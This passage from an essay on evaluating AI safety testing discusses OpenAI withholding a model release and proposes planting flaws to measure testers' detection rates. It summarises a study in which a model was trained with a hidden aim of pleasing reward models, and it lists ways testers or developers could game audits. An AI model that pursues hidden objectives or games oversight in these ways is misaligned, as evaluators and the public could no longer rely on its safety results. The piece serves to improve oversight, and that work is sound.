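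These decisions don't show how OpenAI would behave in quieter times. It announced the GPT-6.1 decision the day before a White House meeting with AI executives, after a summer of bad publicity, when a risky launch would have hurt the company more than usual. If Woods's account is right, safety staff have the most influence at such moments. A better test will come when a model narrowly misses the bar, a competitor has just released a stronger one and nothing has gone wrong for a year.

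Outside scientists mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but objected to the company making it alone. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that outsiders need a way to find out how companies reach such decisions and that independent oversight is necessary. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying problem. A retest should therefore include situations the developer did not use to fix the model.

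### Planted flaws

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because its testers found something. When testers find nothing, the people deciding on a release need to know how likely the testers were to notice a flaw if there was one. One way to measure this is to plant flaws and count how many the testers find.

Airports test the staff who X-ray hand luggage with software called threat image projection, which occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software reveals that the threat was false; otherwise it records a miss. After enough images, a supervisor knows what share of the false threats each screener detects. Real threats are far too rare to provide such a measure. The images also give screeners a reason to keep looking. However, the method measures only how well screeners find the kinds of threat in the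 software's library, and a screener who has seen the same pictures many times may recognise them more easily than a real bomb.

Marks and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with an AI model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic. They trained a model to have the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. The training included descriptions of supposed quirks in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model then added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

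Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Access seems to have made the difference, but four teams is a very small sample. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. The effect of a shorter deadline can't be judged from this exercise, because every team had the same three days. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, which probably made them more suspicious than people doing a routine test.

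### A detection rate as a target

A client could use planted flaws to replace the count of attacks as a measure of testers' work. Suppose an independent organisation prepares a copy of a model with 20 planted flaws. Some could come from extra training, but others are cheaper. It might, for instance, switch off the safeguards for requests in one language, or for one topic after the fortieth message of a conversation. Two teams then test the copy:

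| Team | Attacks | Planted flaws found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| B | 400 | 12 of 20 | 60% |

A client that counts attacks can rank one team well ahead of another that did better work. If the target is instead to find planted flaws, a tester can benefit from spending three hours on a long conversation, as long as some of those flaws appear only in long conversations.

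The client can also use the detection rate to estimate how many real flaws the testers missed. If Team B also finds 18 real flaws, and real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, there are about 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 real flaws, so 12 remain unfound. This estimate is rough because there are only 20 planted flaws. The 95% confidence interval for Team B's detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, which corresponds to between 22 and 50 real flaws. Combining five such tests would narrow the interval to about ten percentage points on either side.

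A developer that kept these records could see what it loses by shortening its tests. If the detection rate fell from 60% to 35%, a manager could no longer treat a clean report from the shorter test as equally reassuring.

The same method works for people who read transcripts, and there it costs very little. Suppose a reviewer has four hours to check 500 transcripts, or less than 30 seconds for each, and a colleague has inserted cheating into 20 of them. A reviewer who reads 100 carefully and marks the rest as checked will find about four of the 20. The colleague can then see that the record contains false entries, which timesheets and signatures can't show.

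Testers could also game a detection rate:

- **Recognising the plants.** Flaws that one organisation has planted by the same method may resemble each other, and testers who learn the pattern could search for it directly. If they have access to an earlier version of the model, they could compare the two and look only at what has changed.
- **Stopping early.** Testers who know that there are 20 planted flaws may stop once they have found most of them. The client should keep the number secret and vary it.
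- **Ignoring real flaws.** If only planted flaws count, a tester has no reason to investigate anything else. The client should give the same credit for real flaws and reveal which were which only after the final report.

The developer has an incentive to cheat as well. It could plant obvious flaws, let its testers find 95% of them and advertise the figure in its system card. An outside organisation should therefore choose the flaws, set their difficulty by trying them on other teams, and stop using each flaw after testers have seen it.

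Planting flaws also takes time from the rest of the test, since testers will spend hours confirming flaws that nobody needs to fix. The altered copy may behave differently from the model the developer releases, and if it contains a dangerous flaw, somebody has to guard it and delete it afterwards. A developer with a ten-day testing window would do better to measure its teams on an older model between launches, and use the window to search the new model for real flaws.
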